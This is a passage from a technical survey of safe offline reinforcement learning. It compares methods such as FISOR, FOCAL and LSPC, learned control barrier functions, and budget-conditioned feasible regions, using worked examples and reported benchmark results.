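The Gaussian policy had a higher cost on every task and exceeded the limit on five of them. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a poor fit to the data both inside and outside the feasible region. A Gaussian can fit poorly by averaging between safe actions, or by being so wide that it produces extreme actions absent from the data, where Q_h is least reliable. The ablation does not separate these two effects. Both matter for FISOR because it uses Q_h again when it chooses an action.

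### Choosing the safest of 16 candidates

FISOR samples 16 actions and executes the one with the lowest Q_h. This is a strong safeguard if the critic ranks the actions correctly. Even if half of the model's actions were unsafe, all 16 samples would be unsafe only about once in 65,000 decisions.

Selecting the candidate with the lowest estimated risk favours those whose risk the critic underestimates. Expectile regression avoids this bias during training, but candidate selection reintroduces it at run time. With 16 equally risky candidates and independent standard normal errors, the lowest estimate is on average 1.77 below the true value.

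Suppose 1% of the model's actions are dangerous and the critic wrongly scores them as the safest. A controller that draws a single action takes a dangerous one in 1% of its decisions. A controller that draws 16 candidates and executes the one scored safest does so in 15% of its decisions, and with 64 candidates in 47%. Drawing more candidates therefore reduces the risk from dangerous actions that the critic scores correctly, but increases the risk from those it wrongly scores as safe.

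The candidates come from a model of logged actions, so most should lie where the critic had training data. A mistake at run time also affects only one decision, whereas a mistake in a training target spreads to earlier states.

The selection rule also ignores reward. This makes little difference far from danger. With two-valued labels, the exact Q_h of every action there is −1, so the choice depends on noise in the critic and is close to a random draw from the policy. Nearer the boundary, the rule can discard high-reward actions that the weights favoured. On CarPush1, Zheng and colleagues found that using more candidates made the policy more conservative but had little effect on whether it met the cost limit.

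### A generator trained on low-cost actions

A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) runs its network once for each action, whereas a diffusion model runs its network several times. The CVAE's encoder turns a state and a logged action into a normal distribution over a short list of numbers z, called the latent code. Its decoder turns the state and the code back into an action. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. At run time there is no logged action, so the controller draws z from the standard normal distribution and decodes it. Different codes can stand for different manoeuvres, such as swerving left and swerving right.

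Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a CVAE to separate safety from reward. Their method, LSPC, has two stages:

1. Train the CVAE on the log with weights exp(λ(V_c − Q_c)), so that actions with a low future cost count most.
2. Train a second encoder, which sees only the state, to choose codes that decode to rewarding actions. Its weights are exp(ζ(Q_r − V_r)), and the decoder does not change.

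The first stage alone gives a cautious policy, LSPC-S, which draws codes only from near zero, where the normal distribution has most of its probability. The second stage gives LSPC-O, which optimises reward within the same region. Koirala and colleagues thus replace FISOR's test on each action with a limit on what the decoder can produce.

The limit is relative, however, because every logged action keeps some weight. Suppose 95% of the logged actions in a state are unsafe and have an expected cost 3 units higher than the safe ones. With λ = 1, each unsafe action has 5% of the weight of a safe one, but unsafe actions are so common that they still make up 49% of what the CVAE learns to generate. Restricting the codes to values near zero selects typical actions, and here an unsafe action is about as typical as a safe one. A larger λ would reduce the unsafe share but rely more heavily on the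 cost estimates.

### How exponential weights magnify errors

FISOR, FAWAC and LSPC all compute their weights by exponentiating an estimated advantage. With α₁ = 3, overestimating the advantage by 0.5 multiplies the weight by 4.5, and overestimating it by 1 multiplies the weight by 20. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* analyses this effect and proposes an alternative, FOCAL.

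The analysis treats the advantage error as normally distributed across training runs. If its mean is zero and its standard deviation is σ, the average weight is the true weight times exp(α²σ²/2), where α is the factor that multiplies the advantage in the exponent. The variance of the weight, divided by the square of the true weight, is:

exp(α²σ²) · (exp(α²σ²) − 1)

The table applies both formulas to FISOR's setting of α = 3, without the cap.

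| Standard deviation of the advantage error | Average weight, relative to the true weight | Standard deviation of the weight, relative to the true weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 90 | 8,100 |

For an update based on the critic's gradient, the theorem's upper bound on the variance is proportional to the variance of the critic's error. Doubling the error's standard deviation from 0.5 to 1 therefore multiplies this bound by four, whereas it multiplies the variance of the exponential weight by about 800,000.

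The comparison overstates the difference in practice. FISOR caps weights at 100, which keeps the standard deviation of any weight at or below 50 but introduces bias. If the error in the estimated advantage has a standard deviation of 1, about 6% of actions with a true advantage of zero would get a weight of 100 instead of 1.

The bound for the gradient update also contains a term proportional to 1/σ_dec², where σ_dec is the standard deviation of noise that the analysis adds to the decoder's output. FOCAL's training loss evaluates the critic without that noise, so the theorem describes a smoothed version of the actual update. The difference matters because a critic with accurate values can still have a badly wrong slope. For example, an error of 0.01 sin(1000a) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10.

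### FOCAL: one critic's gradient per transition

FOCAL learns V_h and Q_h in the same way as FISOR and builds its policy on LSPC's CVAE. It applies the split between feasible and infeasible states to individual transitions. For a logged action a and its reconstruction â, the loss is:

- (a − â)² − λ_r Q_r(s, â) if V_h(s) ≤ 0 and Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0;
- (a − â)² + λ_h Q_h(s, â) if V_h(s) > 0 and Q_h(s, a) > 0.

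The usual penalty on the codes applies in both cases. Each transition uses the gradient of only one critic, so FOCAL doesn't need a coefficient to weigh reward against safety. The step sizes λ_r and λ_h are 2.5 divided by the average size of the critic's output in the batch.

Setting the derivative of the first loss to zero shows what the decoder learns to reproduce:

â = a + (λ_r/2) · (slope of Q_r at â)

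Suppose λ_r is 0.05, a driver braked at 0.4 of full force, and Q_r rises by 4 for each unit less of braking. The target is then 0.3. Weighted cloning can only shift probability among logged actions, while FOCAL can move to an action that nobody took. FOCAL therefore makes better use of an accurate critic, but the critic's errors also affect it more. During training, its only protection against overvalued actions is the imitation term (a − â)². *Safe Score Matching* also follows one critic's gradient in each kind of state, but it trains online and has no imitation term.

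In feasible states, no term in the loss pushes the action away from danger. The analysis shows that Q_h at the target is at most λ_r L_r L_h/2, where L_r and L_h are the steepest slopes of the two critics. This bound is weak near the boundary, where it matters most, because L_h is large there. With two-valued labels, Q_h can rise from −1 to nearly 25 between a safe action and an unsafe one.

FOCAL drops all other transitions from policy training. Some are unsafe actions in feasible states, which FISOR also gives no weight. The others have V_h(s) > 0 but Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0, which FOCAL treats as a contradiction between the critics. However, with an expectile of τ = 0.9, this combination occurs even when both critics are perfectly fitted. In the example where half of the logged actions are safe, V_h is positive, so FOCAL discards the safe actions and trains on the unsafe ones, relying on the gradient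 of Q_h to improve them. FISOR instead gives the safe actions its maximum weight.

On AntVelocity, where a four-legged robot must run below a speed limit, these transitions made up less than 5% of each batch, and including them had little effect on reward or cost. They should be more common in tasks where many states lie close to the boundary.

### Narrower sampling near danger

At run time, FOCAL draws codes with a standard deviation that depends on the estimated danger:

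σ_z(s) = −V_h(s), limited to the range from 0.1 to 1

The codes have their full spread at V_h = −1, where the critic predicts no violation, and half of it at −0.5. From −0.1 upwards, which includes all infeasible states, the spread is 0.1 and the decoder produces mostly typical actions. FOCAL also limits every number in the code to between −0.5 and 0.5, following LSPC's software. At the full spread, 62% of the numbers hit one of these limits, so the sampling is narrower than under the formula alone.

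FOCAL then decodes 16 candidates, keeps those with Q_h ≤ 0 and executes the one with the highest Q_r. If none passes, it executes the candidate with the lowest Q_h, as FISOR always does. Like MoViL's run-time check, this rule uses the safety estimate as a threshold, so the choice among the actions that pass can depend on reward.

An ablation compared the adaptive spread with fixed spreads of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. On AntVelocity and CarRun, every setting had a cost of zero. On CarGoal1, the fixed settings had normalized costs of 1.63, 1.36 and 1.43, and the adaptive one had 0.80. On DroneRun, the fixed settings had costs of 0.80, 1.26 and 1.33, and the adaptive one had 0.58. The narrowest fixed setting had the highest cost on DroneRun, so narrower sampling is not safer in itself. The adaptive result on that task had a standard deviation of 0.38 across training runs, so its lead over the widest setting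 could be due to chance.

Varying the number of candidate actions gave some evidence of selection bias. On Hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit, going from 1 candidate to 16 raised reward from 0.50 to 0.83 and lowered cost from 0.40 to 0. But going from 16 to 64 lowered reward on all five tasks tested, by 0.02 to 0.06. A controller that takes the maximum of noisy reward estimates would show this pattern, because a larger draw is more likely to include an action whose reward the critic overestimates. The differences are small, though, and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* suggests that reward fell on one of the tasks because larger draws favour actions with a lower estimated hazard.

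The most direct test of the critique of exponential weights replaced FOCAL's gradient terms with FISOR's capped weights and kept the critics, the choice of transitions and the run-time procedure. On AntVelocity and DroneCircle, the cost of the weighted version fluctuated more during training and exceeded the limit at several points, while FOCAL's stayed below it. Yet FISOR, which uses the same capped weights with a diffusion model, ended with a cost of zero on both tasks. A policy trained with exponential weights can therefore be safe, and the instability may come from combining them with a CVAE.

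FOCAL has a clearer advantage in speed. Running 1,000 steps of a walking-robot task, including the simulation, took 1.43 seconds with FOCAL and about 18 seconds with FISOR. Both are fast enough for a robot that makes ten decisions a second, but a robot that makes 100 has only 10 milliseconds for each, and FISOR took about 18 milliseconds per step on this hardware.

Both methods depend on the critic Q_h to recognise dangerous actions, and FOCAL's tests measured how often it fails to. The critic had classified the executed action as feasible in 25.7% of the steps later followed by a violation on DroneRun, 22.1% on AntCircle and 12.5% on CarCircle. Not all of these are critic errors, since the action may have been safe and a later one may have caused the violation. The figures would also include actions that pass the filter because the critic underestimates their risk. The critic also made the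 opposite error, classifying the executed action as infeasible in 9% to 32% of the steps that no violation followed, depending on the task.

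## Control barrier functions learned from demonstrations and logs

FISOR and FOCAL correct a policy at run time by drawing 16 candidate actions and choosing among them, which fails if none of the candidates is safe. A controller with a control barrier function (CBF) instead calculates the action closest to the policy's proposal that keeps the system inside a safe set. Engineers usually derive CBFs by hand from a model of the system, which is hard for complex systems, so several groups have tried to learn them from records of the system's operation.

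### The barrier condition

The theory works in continuous time and usually assumes that the action enters the dynamics linearly:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the state, u is the action, f(x) is how the state would change without any action and g(x) is the effect of the action.

A CBF is a smooth function B that is at least 0 on a set of states C, which must contain no unsafe states. The sign is the reverse of that for h and V_h, which are at most 0 when a state is safe or feasible. At every state in C, at least one available action must satisfy:

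∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −κB(x)

The left side is the rate at which B changes, and κ is a positive constant. The general definition replaces κB with any strictly increasing function of B that is zero when B is zero. B can fall quickly far from the boundary of C, but it must fall more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it cannot fall at all.

A controller that always satisfies this condition keeps the system in C, because the derivative of e^(κt)B is e^(κt)(dB/dt + κB), which is then never negative. So e^(κt)B(t) ≥ B(0), or equivalently B(t) ≥ e^(−κt)B(0), and B stays nonnegative if it starts nonnegative.

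If the state leaves C and the controller can still satisfy the same inequality there, B rises back towards zero. Starting from −1, it rises at least as fast as −e^(−κt). *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) therefore requires the condition on a region somewhat larger than C.

For a one-dimensional example, take a trolley whose speed the controller sets directly. Let B = d, its distance from a wall in metres, and let u be its speed towards the wall. B changes at a rate of −u, so the condition is u ≤ κd. With κ = 0.5 per second, the speed limit at 8 metres is 4 m/s. If the policy proposes 10 m/s, the safety filter solves:

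minimise (u − 10)² subject to u ≤ 4

The filter returns 4 m/s, and it would leave a proposal of 3 m/s unchanged. With several actions, the filter minimises ‖u − u_ref‖², where u_ref is the proposed action, subject to the barrier condition and the limits on each action. This is a quadratic program, which has a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and standard software solves it fast enough for real-time control.

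For the braking car, B = d does not work. Its rate of change is −v, which the brakes cannot alter at once. A suitable barrier is B = d − v²/10, the distance left over after full braking. If u is the deceleration, from 0 to 5 m/s², the condition becomes:

u ≥ 5(1 − κB/v)

At 12 metres and 10 m/s, B is 2. With κ = 1, the filter requires at least 4 m/s² of braking, so it overrides a driver who coasts but not one who brakes at 4.5 m/s². With κ = 5, it would allow coasting. At 10 metres and the same speed, it requires full braking for any κ.

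Large values of κ are risky for a controller that holds each action for a tenth of a second. Setting κ = 20 allows the car to coast at 10.6 metres. One step later, it is at 9.6 metres and can no longer stop. For this car, keeping κ times the step length at or below 1 prevents this.

### Barrier-value functions and the need for a model

The car's barrier is −V_h*, which also works as a barrier for other systems if V_h* is smooth. At a feasible state, the safest action never raises V_h*, so it never lowers −V_h*, and the barrier condition holds for every κ. No barrier can have a safe set larger than the feasible region. However, V_h* isn't always smooth. Where swerving left and right are equally good, it has a kink and no well-defined slope.

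Choi and colleagues (2021) joined the two theories in the control barrier-value function. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, define it as the solution of this equation, where ℓ = −h is at least 0 at safe states:

min{ max over u of ∇B · (f(x) + g(x)u), ℓ(x) − B(x) } = 0

This is the Hamilton-Jacobi equation for a value that no longer changes with time, with the signs reversed and no disturbance. Neither term can be negative, so B never exceeds ℓ, which keeps unsafe states out of C, and there is always an action that keeps B from falling.

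A filter that used only the sign of V_h* would let the driver coast to 10 metres and then brake fully. The barrier condition also uses the size and slope of B, so a filter based on it can begin braking earlier and more gently.

The slope is also why the filter needs a dynamics model. B depends only on the state, so the filter needs the dynamics f and g to compute how an action will change B. FISOR's Q_h takes the action as an input, so it can score an action without predicting the next state.

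### Safe demonstrations and an artificial boundary

Robey and colleagues assume that f and g are known exactly and that an expert has supplied state-action pairs from safe operation. Safe examples alone are not enough, because a B equal to 1 everywhere would satisfy the barrier condition at all of them. To get unsafe examples, they draw a ball of radius ε around each recorded state, call the union of the balls D, and label a thin layer around D as unsafe. The points in this layer need no actions, so a computer can generate them.

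Training then looks for the B with the smallest norm, which favours smooth functions, that satisfies three constraints:

- B ≥ γ_safe at recorded states far enough from the layer;
- B ≤ −γ_unsafe at the sampled points in the layer;
- ∇B · (f + gu) + κB ≥ γ_dyn at every recorded state, with u the expert's action there.

The expert's action proves that a suitable action exists. Robey and colleagues note that the best demonstrations show how to move away from danger.

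These constraints apply only at sampled points, and the margins γ extend them to the states in between. Let q be the left side of the third constraint, and suppose its slope near a sample is at most L_q. Within ε of the sample, q is at least γ_dyn − L_q ε, which is non-negative if ε ≤ γ_dyn/L_q. Similarly, the spacing of the points in the layer must be less than γ_unsafe divided by the steepest slope of B there. If all the conditions hold, B is a valid barrier on D and its safe set lies inside D.

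This guarantee holds for a learned function, but it requires very dense data. In a two-dimensional test, Robey and colleagues used ε = 0.0167 and γ_dyn = 0.01, so L_q could be at most 0.6. Covering a region one unit across at that spacing takes roughly 60² = 3,600 samples in two dimensions and 60⁶, or about 47 billion, in six. They acknowledge this exponential growth and point out that expert data concentrate on the part of the state space that matters.

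In that test the expert moved around the origin, and a state was safe if neither coordinate exceeded 1. The recorded states covered a ring with radii from 0.13 to 0.47. The learned safe set was a narrower ring, from 0.23 to 0.40, with about half the area, because B needs some distance to fall from its positive margin to its negative one. The hole in the middle of the ring is safe but was labeled unsafe. For such cases, Robey and colleagues propose letting a safe region keep its safe label if C completely surrounds it, since the system cannot leave the region without passing through C.

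In this test, the theorem's conditions were checked using the slopes at the sample points. Slopes can be steeper between samples, so the check is a close approximation, not a proof.

A larger test involved two simulated aircraft that had to stay at least 0.5 units apart, with a six-dimensional joint state. One set of demonstrations came from 400 runs of an existing controller, and another came from people steering the aircraft in a web-based simulator. Unsafe labels came from the separation rule, with a 10% margin, instead of the edge of the data. Both learned barriers steered the aircraft away from each other for every starting position tested, although a barrier derived by hand let them pass closer together. Robey and colleagues explicitly verified the theorem's conditions only in the two-dimensional test.

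Exact dynamics are rare in practice. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, replace f and g with models whose errors are at most Δ_F and Δ_G. They also replace the state with an estimate, for example from a camera image, whose error is at most Δ_X. The barrier condition then has to hold with two amounts subtracted:

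∇B · (f̂ + ĝu) + κB − ‖∇B‖(Δ_F + Δ_G‖u‖) − LΔ_X ≥ 0

The hats mark the models. L is an upper bound on how fast the other terms change with the state, and it grows with the size of the action.

For the car at 10 m/s, the slope of B is 1 with respect to distance and −2 with respect to speed, so ‖∇B‖ is about 2.24. If Δ_F is 0.1 and the other errors are zero, the filter subtracts 0.22. The braking required at 12 metres rises from 4 to 4.1 m/s². At 10 metres it rises to 5.1 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver. B is then no longer a valid barrier, and the engineer needs one with a smaller safe set.

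Lindemann and colleagues prove the same kind of guarantee as before, provided the error bounds hold at every relevant state. They tested the method on lane keeping in the driving simulator CARLA, using demonstrations in which a controller that knew the full state made a left turn. They fitted a model of the car and set both dynamics errors to an estimated 0.1.

An algorithm finds the edge of the data by counting, for each recorded state, how many other states have it among their 200 nearest neighbours. States at the edge have low counts, and the algorithm labels those below a threshold "unsafe". In CARLA, the threshold was set so that 40% of the recorded states were labelled unsafe, although all of them were safe.

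When B is a neural network, the constraints become penalties in a training loss, and the trained barrier may violate some of them. Lindemann and colleagues accept a "satisfactory" fit and adjust the settings if the fit falls short. Their theorem does not cover a barrier that still violates a constraint.

### Rare actions and penalised states

In-distribution barrier functions, which Castañeda and colleagues introduced in 2023, also need only safe trajectories, but they derive the unsafe labels from unusual actions. As Tabbara and Sibai (2025) describe in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, the method trains a policy to imitate the data and draws random actions at each recorded state. If the imitation policy gives an action a probability density below a threshold p, the method labels the resulting state as out of distribution and treats it as unsafe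 during training.

However, a rare action can lead to an ordinary state. Suppose drivers 30 metres from the wall at 10 m/s always coast. Light braking there would be rare, but it leads to a slightly lower speed at 29 metres. Slower drivers pass through that state safely every day, so it would receive both labels.

Tabbara and Sibai think this happened when they ran the method on a simple navigation task, where the recorded paths lay close together. An imitation policy with the in-distribution filter reached the goal in 9.6% of runs, compared with 96.2% without a filter. The result depends heavily on p. Tabbara and Sibai used the same general settings for all the barriers and found that some values of p require retuning the other settings, so the method's developers might have obtained better results.

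The conservative control barrier function method trains on safe and unsafe trajectories and uses a penalty instead of a label for unseen states. If the dynamics are unknown, it fits a neural network model of them to the log. The loss trains the barrier function B to be positive at states labelled safe and negative at states labelled unsafe. It also encourages B to satisfy the barrier condition on transitions into safe states and violate it on transitions into unsafe ones. A further term discourages abrupt changes in B.

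The penalty adapts conservative Q-learning, an offline method that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data. At each safe state, the model predicts the next state x′_v for several random actions v, and training reduces:

T ln Σ exp(B(x′_v)/T)

This is a smooth version of the maximum that gets closer to the true maximum as T decreases. With T = 1 and values of 0.5, 0.5 and 2, the state with value 2 receives 69% of the downward push. The labels counteract this push at recorded safe states, but nothing counteracts it at unseen states, so B decreases there.

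Conservative Q-learning also raises the values of logged actions. Tabbara and Sibai leave this out, so that the labels and the barrier condition determine B where there are data. Versions that included it generally did worse.

Unlike a label, the penalty does not fix the sign of B at an unseen state. If the penalty is too weak, B stays positive there and the filter treats the state as safe. Tabbara and Sibai acknowledge that the penalty's weight and T need tuning for B to classify unseen states well.

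In the simple navigation task, the penalty made no difference to safety. The imitation policy alone collided in 21.8% of 500 runs, but it never collided when filtered by the conservative barrier or by the same barrier trained without the penalty. The penalty mattered much more when the controller saw only an overhead image. With the penalty, the filtered imitation policy collided in none of 50 runs and reached the goal in 86%. Without it, the policy collided in 6% and reached the goal in 68%. No collisions in 50 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of almost 6%.

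Results for the walking and swimming robots were mixed. Tabbara and Sibai applied each filter to five policies trained offline. The table shows average normalized cost.

| Robot | No filter | Barrier without the penalty | Conservative barrier | In-distribution barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1.49 | 2.34 | 0.59 | 5.10 |
| Hopper | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 2.23 |

A learned filter can make a controller less safe. On Swimmer, the barrier without the penalty raised the plain imitation policy's cost from 2.26 to 5.05. Tabbara and Sibai suggest that the cause is a larger shift between the training data and the states visited in operation. Every correction moves the system away from the behaviour in the log, and a developer who cannot collect new data cannot retrain the filter on the states that result.

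The choice of policy often mattered more than the filter. On Hopper, a policy that imitated only the safe trajectories had a cost of 0.03 with no filter and 0.05 with the conservative filter, at almost the same reward. On Swimmer, this policy with the conservative filter reached a reward of 0.45 at a cost of 0.03, while FISOR had a reward of −0.08 at a cost of 0.01.

### The last seconds before a collision

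Labels that record only whether a state is safe now would mark the car at 8 metres and 10 m/s as safe, although B should be −2 there. A network can fit such labels with a B that stays positive until the last step before the impact and then drops. A filter that uses this B would intervene when braking can no longer prevent the impact.

Tabbara and Sibai's tests hardly expose this problem, because the agent in their navigation tasks sets its velocity directly and can stop at once, and because they leave a band 3 units wide around the obstacle out of the training data. Tabbara and Sibai suggest that methods closer to dynamic programming may be needed when a log comes with a description of failure instead of labels.

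*Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (Yu, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) labels every state on a collision-free trajectory as safe and the collision itself as unsafe. It leaves the nine steps before a collision (1.8 seconds in the paper's simulations) unlabelled, and training determines whether those states count as safe.

The method trains a barrier network B, an actor and a rejection model together. The actor is trained to output the action that leads to the highest B, and the rejection model classifies whether the resulting state resembles the training data. Training labels an unlabelled state as safe if the actor's action leads to a state that has B > 0 and passes the rejection model, and as unsafe otherwise. Like MoViL's recursion, this carries information backwards from the collision one step at a time. The method needs a known model of the robot to predict the next state,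 but the action need not enter that model linearly.

The rejection model consists of two classifiers with different thresholds, 0.1 and 0.9, and a state passes only if both classify it as safe. This tests the classifiers' confidence more than whether the state resembles their training data, so a state far from all the data can still pass if both are confident that it is safe.

Yu and colleagues also enforce the barrier condition at the actor's action during training, whereas earlier methods enforce it at the recorded safe actions. The definition requires only one suitable action per state, so a recorded action can be safe and still break the condition. For example, at 12 metres and 10 m/s with κ = 1, the car's true barrier requires braking of at least 4 m/s². A driver who brakes at 2.5 m/s² for a moment is still safe, because there is time to brake harder, but that action breaks the condition.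 Enforcing the condition at such actions would distort B, and a log with many driving styles contains many of them.

The method also divides B by its average over a sample of safe states. This prevents B from shrinking towards zero everywhere, which would make every violation of the training constraints tiny. Without this step, training sometimes diverged for two of the three simulated vehicles.

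They then tested the method on a real wheeled robot with a top speed of 0.22 m/s. The data were 40 minutes of manual driving around pedestrians, including about 25 minutes of deliberate failures. At run time the robot samples actions instead of solving a quadratic program. It discards those whose next state fails either check and takes the remaining action that makes the most progress. If every action fails, the algorithm reports an error.

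| Controller | Successful runs out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues' method | 28 |
| Standard learned barrier | 14 |
| Repulsion from obstacles within 1.5 m | 24 |
| ROS1 navigation software | 24 |
| ROS2 navigation software | 26 |

The new method has a large advantage over the standard learned barrier, but its two-run lead over the ROS2 software, which needs no such training data, could easily be due to chance. Both of the new method's failures came from pedestrian movements unlike those in the data. The experiment also relied on deliberately recording failures, which is easy with a slow robot but unacceptable with a ship.

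### Learning the barrier without the model

V-OCBF, short for value-guided offline control barrier function, needs neither labels nor a model to learn B. Tayal and colleagues use a graded ℓ, such as the distance to an obstacle or the margin below a speed limit, and turn the barrier-value equation into a recursion over logged transitions:

target = (1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ min{ℓ(x), B(x′)}

This is FISOR's update with the signs reversed, and expectile regression again stands in for the best action.

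Unlike FISOR, V-OCBF fits a single network directly to the expectile of the targets, so it does not separate good actions from lucky outcomes. Kostrikov and colleagues trained two networks to avoid this problem. Suppose every action at a state leads to B = 1 with probability p and to B = −1 otherwise. With τ = 0.9 and no discount, the state counts as safe when p exceeds 10%. Tayal and colleagues' argument that the expectile is robust to noise holds only in comparison with a strict maximum.

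Tayal and colleagues use a dynamics model only after training the barrier B, because during training the model would have to predict the results of actions that nobody took. A neural network learns f and g from the same log, and the quadratic program uses them with the slope of B to correct an imitation policy.

Tayal and colleagues tested this choice on a vehicle that drives at a constant 0.6 units per second and has to steer around an obstacle of radius 0.2. They trained the competing methods themselves. The log held 1,500 trajectories of 500 steps each, with random steering. The table gives averages over 500 episodes.

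| Controller | Safe episodes |
|---|---|
| Imitation policy alone | 48.9% |
| With Robey and colleagues' barrier | 92.5% |
| With an in-distribution barrier | 92.9% |
| With a conservative barrier | 93.6% |
| With a barrier-value function trained through the learned model | 94.6% |
| FISOR | 95.8% |
| With V-OCBF and the learned model | 98.3% |
| With V-OCBF and the true dynamics | 99.5% |

Using the model only in the filter clearly worked better than also training the barrier through it. V-OCBF still failed in about one episode in 58 with the model, compared with about one in 200 with the true dynamics. Model error may therefore account for most of the failures, but the standard deviations of about 0.5 percentage points make the exact share uncertain.

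If the log drew a new random steering value every hundredth of a second, left and right mostly cancelled out, and a typical trajectory turned by only about 7 degrees in its five seconds, compared with 286 degrees at full lock. Almost no recorded trajectory would then contain an evasive turn, so V-OCBF's recursion would have to assemble one from single steps. The expectile determines how sharp that turn can be. For steering values spread evenly between −1 and 1, the expectile is 0.5 at τ = 0.9 and about 0.82 at τ = 0.99. Apart from discounting, an exact fit would therefore place the boundary where a car with 50% or about 82% of the real steering could just avoid the obstacle. These figures are derived from the loss function, not measured, but they agree with Tayal and colleagues' observation that the safe set grows with τ. The filter may also tolerate an imperfect model because the real car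 can steer more sharply than the barrier assumes.

On five simulated robots with speed limits, V-OCBF had the fewest violations, and FISOR came closest to it. V-OCBF's ℓ was the exact margin below the speed limit. If FISOR was trained with the two-valued labels from its original paper, some of the difference may come from the labels.

### Guarantees when both the barrier and the dynamics are learned

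| Method | Safety information needed | Dynamics | States outside the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues | safe states and actions | known exactly | unsafe layer around the data |
| Lindemann and colleagues | safe states and actions | model with error bounds | edge of the data labelled unsafe |
| Castañeda and colleagues | safe trajectories | learned model | unsafe if a rare action leads there |
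| Yu and colleagues | safe trajectories and collisions | known robot model | a rejection model screens them |
| Tabbara and Sibai | safe and unsafe states | known or learned model | penalty on B |
| Tayal and colleagues | a graded ℓ for every state | learned model, in the filter only | no label or penalty |

The proof that B stays at or above zero requires a valid barrier and correct dynamics, but a weaker guarantee holds if the error in the dynamics is modest. Suppose that B is valid and the filter always satisfies its own condition, but the model misjudges the rate of change of B by up to e. The true rate is then at least −κB − e, and the same argument gives B(t) ≥ −e/κ, so the system can leave the safe set only by a limited amount.

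This weaker result assumes that the filter can still satisfy its condition when B is negative, which requires spare control authority that the car doesn't have at the boundary. If the modelled braking deceleration is 5 m/s² but the brakes deliver only 4.5, a car moving at 10 m/s when it is 10 metres from the wall needs 11.1 metres to stop, so it hits the wall whatever the value of κ.

Errors in B itself are harder to contain because the filter depends on B's slope. V-OCBF's loss compares only values, so the slope can be badly wrong, as it can with FOCAL's critics. The slope may also be uninformative. With two-valued labels and no discount, −V_h* is 1 throughout the feasible region and −25 outside it. A barrier with that shape is flat up to the region's edge, so the filter would allow any action until it was too late. V-OCBF avoids this by using a graded ℓ, but many logs don't include one.

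The quadratic program also lacks some of the protection that V-OCBF had in training. It may select any action within the physical limits, including actions absent from the log, where the learned g is least reliable. Nothing lowers B at unfamiliar states either, so the filter relies on the values the network extrapolates there. Tayal and colleagues let the program violate the barrier condition, with a large penalty, so that it always has a solution. They report that it rarely needed to, but this makes the hard constraint soft at run time.

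Tayal and colleagues claim safety only when the barrier and the dynamics are exact, and they describe their learned barrier as unverified. Tabbara and Sibai offer no formal guarantee, and Yu and colleagues aim for better performance instead of a complete proof. Of these methods, only the one by Lindemann and colleagues has a theorem that allows for model error. The theorem requires a bound on that error at every relevant state and bounds on the slopes of the learned function.

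A neural network's slope is hard to bound tightly. Computing its steepest slope exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general, and the simplest upper bound, the product of the norms of the weight matrices, is very loose. The condition on q also requires a bound on how fast the slope changes, and Robey and colleagues know of no general way to find one except sampling. With a loose bound on L_q of 60 instead of 0.6, the samples would have to be 100 times closer together, which takes 10,000 times as many in two dimensions and a trillion times as many in six.

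## Feasible regions for a nonzero cost budget

A zero-violation constraint can prevent a controller from earning any reward. In Castellano and colleagues' two-action example, a controller that must avoid all damage has to stop immediately, so it earns no reward.

In other tasks no policy can satisfy the constraint. Brahmanage and Kumar test their method on ships in the Singapore Strait, where a violation means coming within 555 metres of another vessel. In the crowded scenarios they selected, the human captains were within that distance 30% of the time. A ship that starts 400 metres from another vessel has violated the constraint before its controller acts.

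A hard constraint also leaves the operator nothing to adjust. In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019) make a similar objection to ordinary cost budgets, which the designer has to choose before training and cannot change afterwards. They train one policy that takes the budget as an input, so an operator can change it while the system is running. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the budget adjustable in offline learning, using a sequence model trained with a Lagrangian-style cost penalty.

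Brahmanage and Kumar also use an adjustable cost budget, but no Lagrange multiplier. Their method, budget-conditioned reachability (BCRL), estimates a feasible region for every budget before it trains the policy.

### One region for each budget

BCRL builds its regions from the lowest achievable future cost, V_c*(s), and the matching Q_c*(s, a) for a given first action. For a budget δ, the feasible states and the admissible actions are:

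S(δ) = { s : V_c*(s) ≤ δ } and A(s, δ) = { a : Q_c*(s, a) ≤ δ }

A larger budget δ can only add states to S(δ) and admissible actions to each state. Every state in S(δ) has at least one admissible action, because the action with the lowest future cost is always admissible.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a detour with no cost or by a shortcut with three unsafe steps, each with a cost of 1. With γ = 0.99, the shortcut has a discounted cost of 2.97. The detour makes the robot's state feasible even with a budget of δ = 0, but the shortcut is admissible only if δ is at least 2.97.

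The robot uses up its budget as it incurs costs, so Brahmanage and Kumar add the running budget to the state, which becomes the pair (s, δ). In a deterministic system they track the exact remainder:

δ′ = (δ − c)/γ

Starting with a budget of 5, the robot has 4.04 left after the first unsafe step, 3.07 after the second and 2.09 after the third, which is too little to take another such shortcut immediately. Dividing by γ expresses the remaining budget in the next step's units, so the budget grows by about 1% in every step without cost. After 35 such steps, the robot has 2.97, which is enough for another shortcut.

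A policy that takes only admissible actions then stays within the budget. Each cost equals δ_t − γδ_{t+1}, so the discounted costs of an episode sum to the initial budget minus a nonnegative remainder. Conversely, a deterministic policy that meets the budget takes only admissible actions, so the restriction does not exclude any reward that such a policy could earn.

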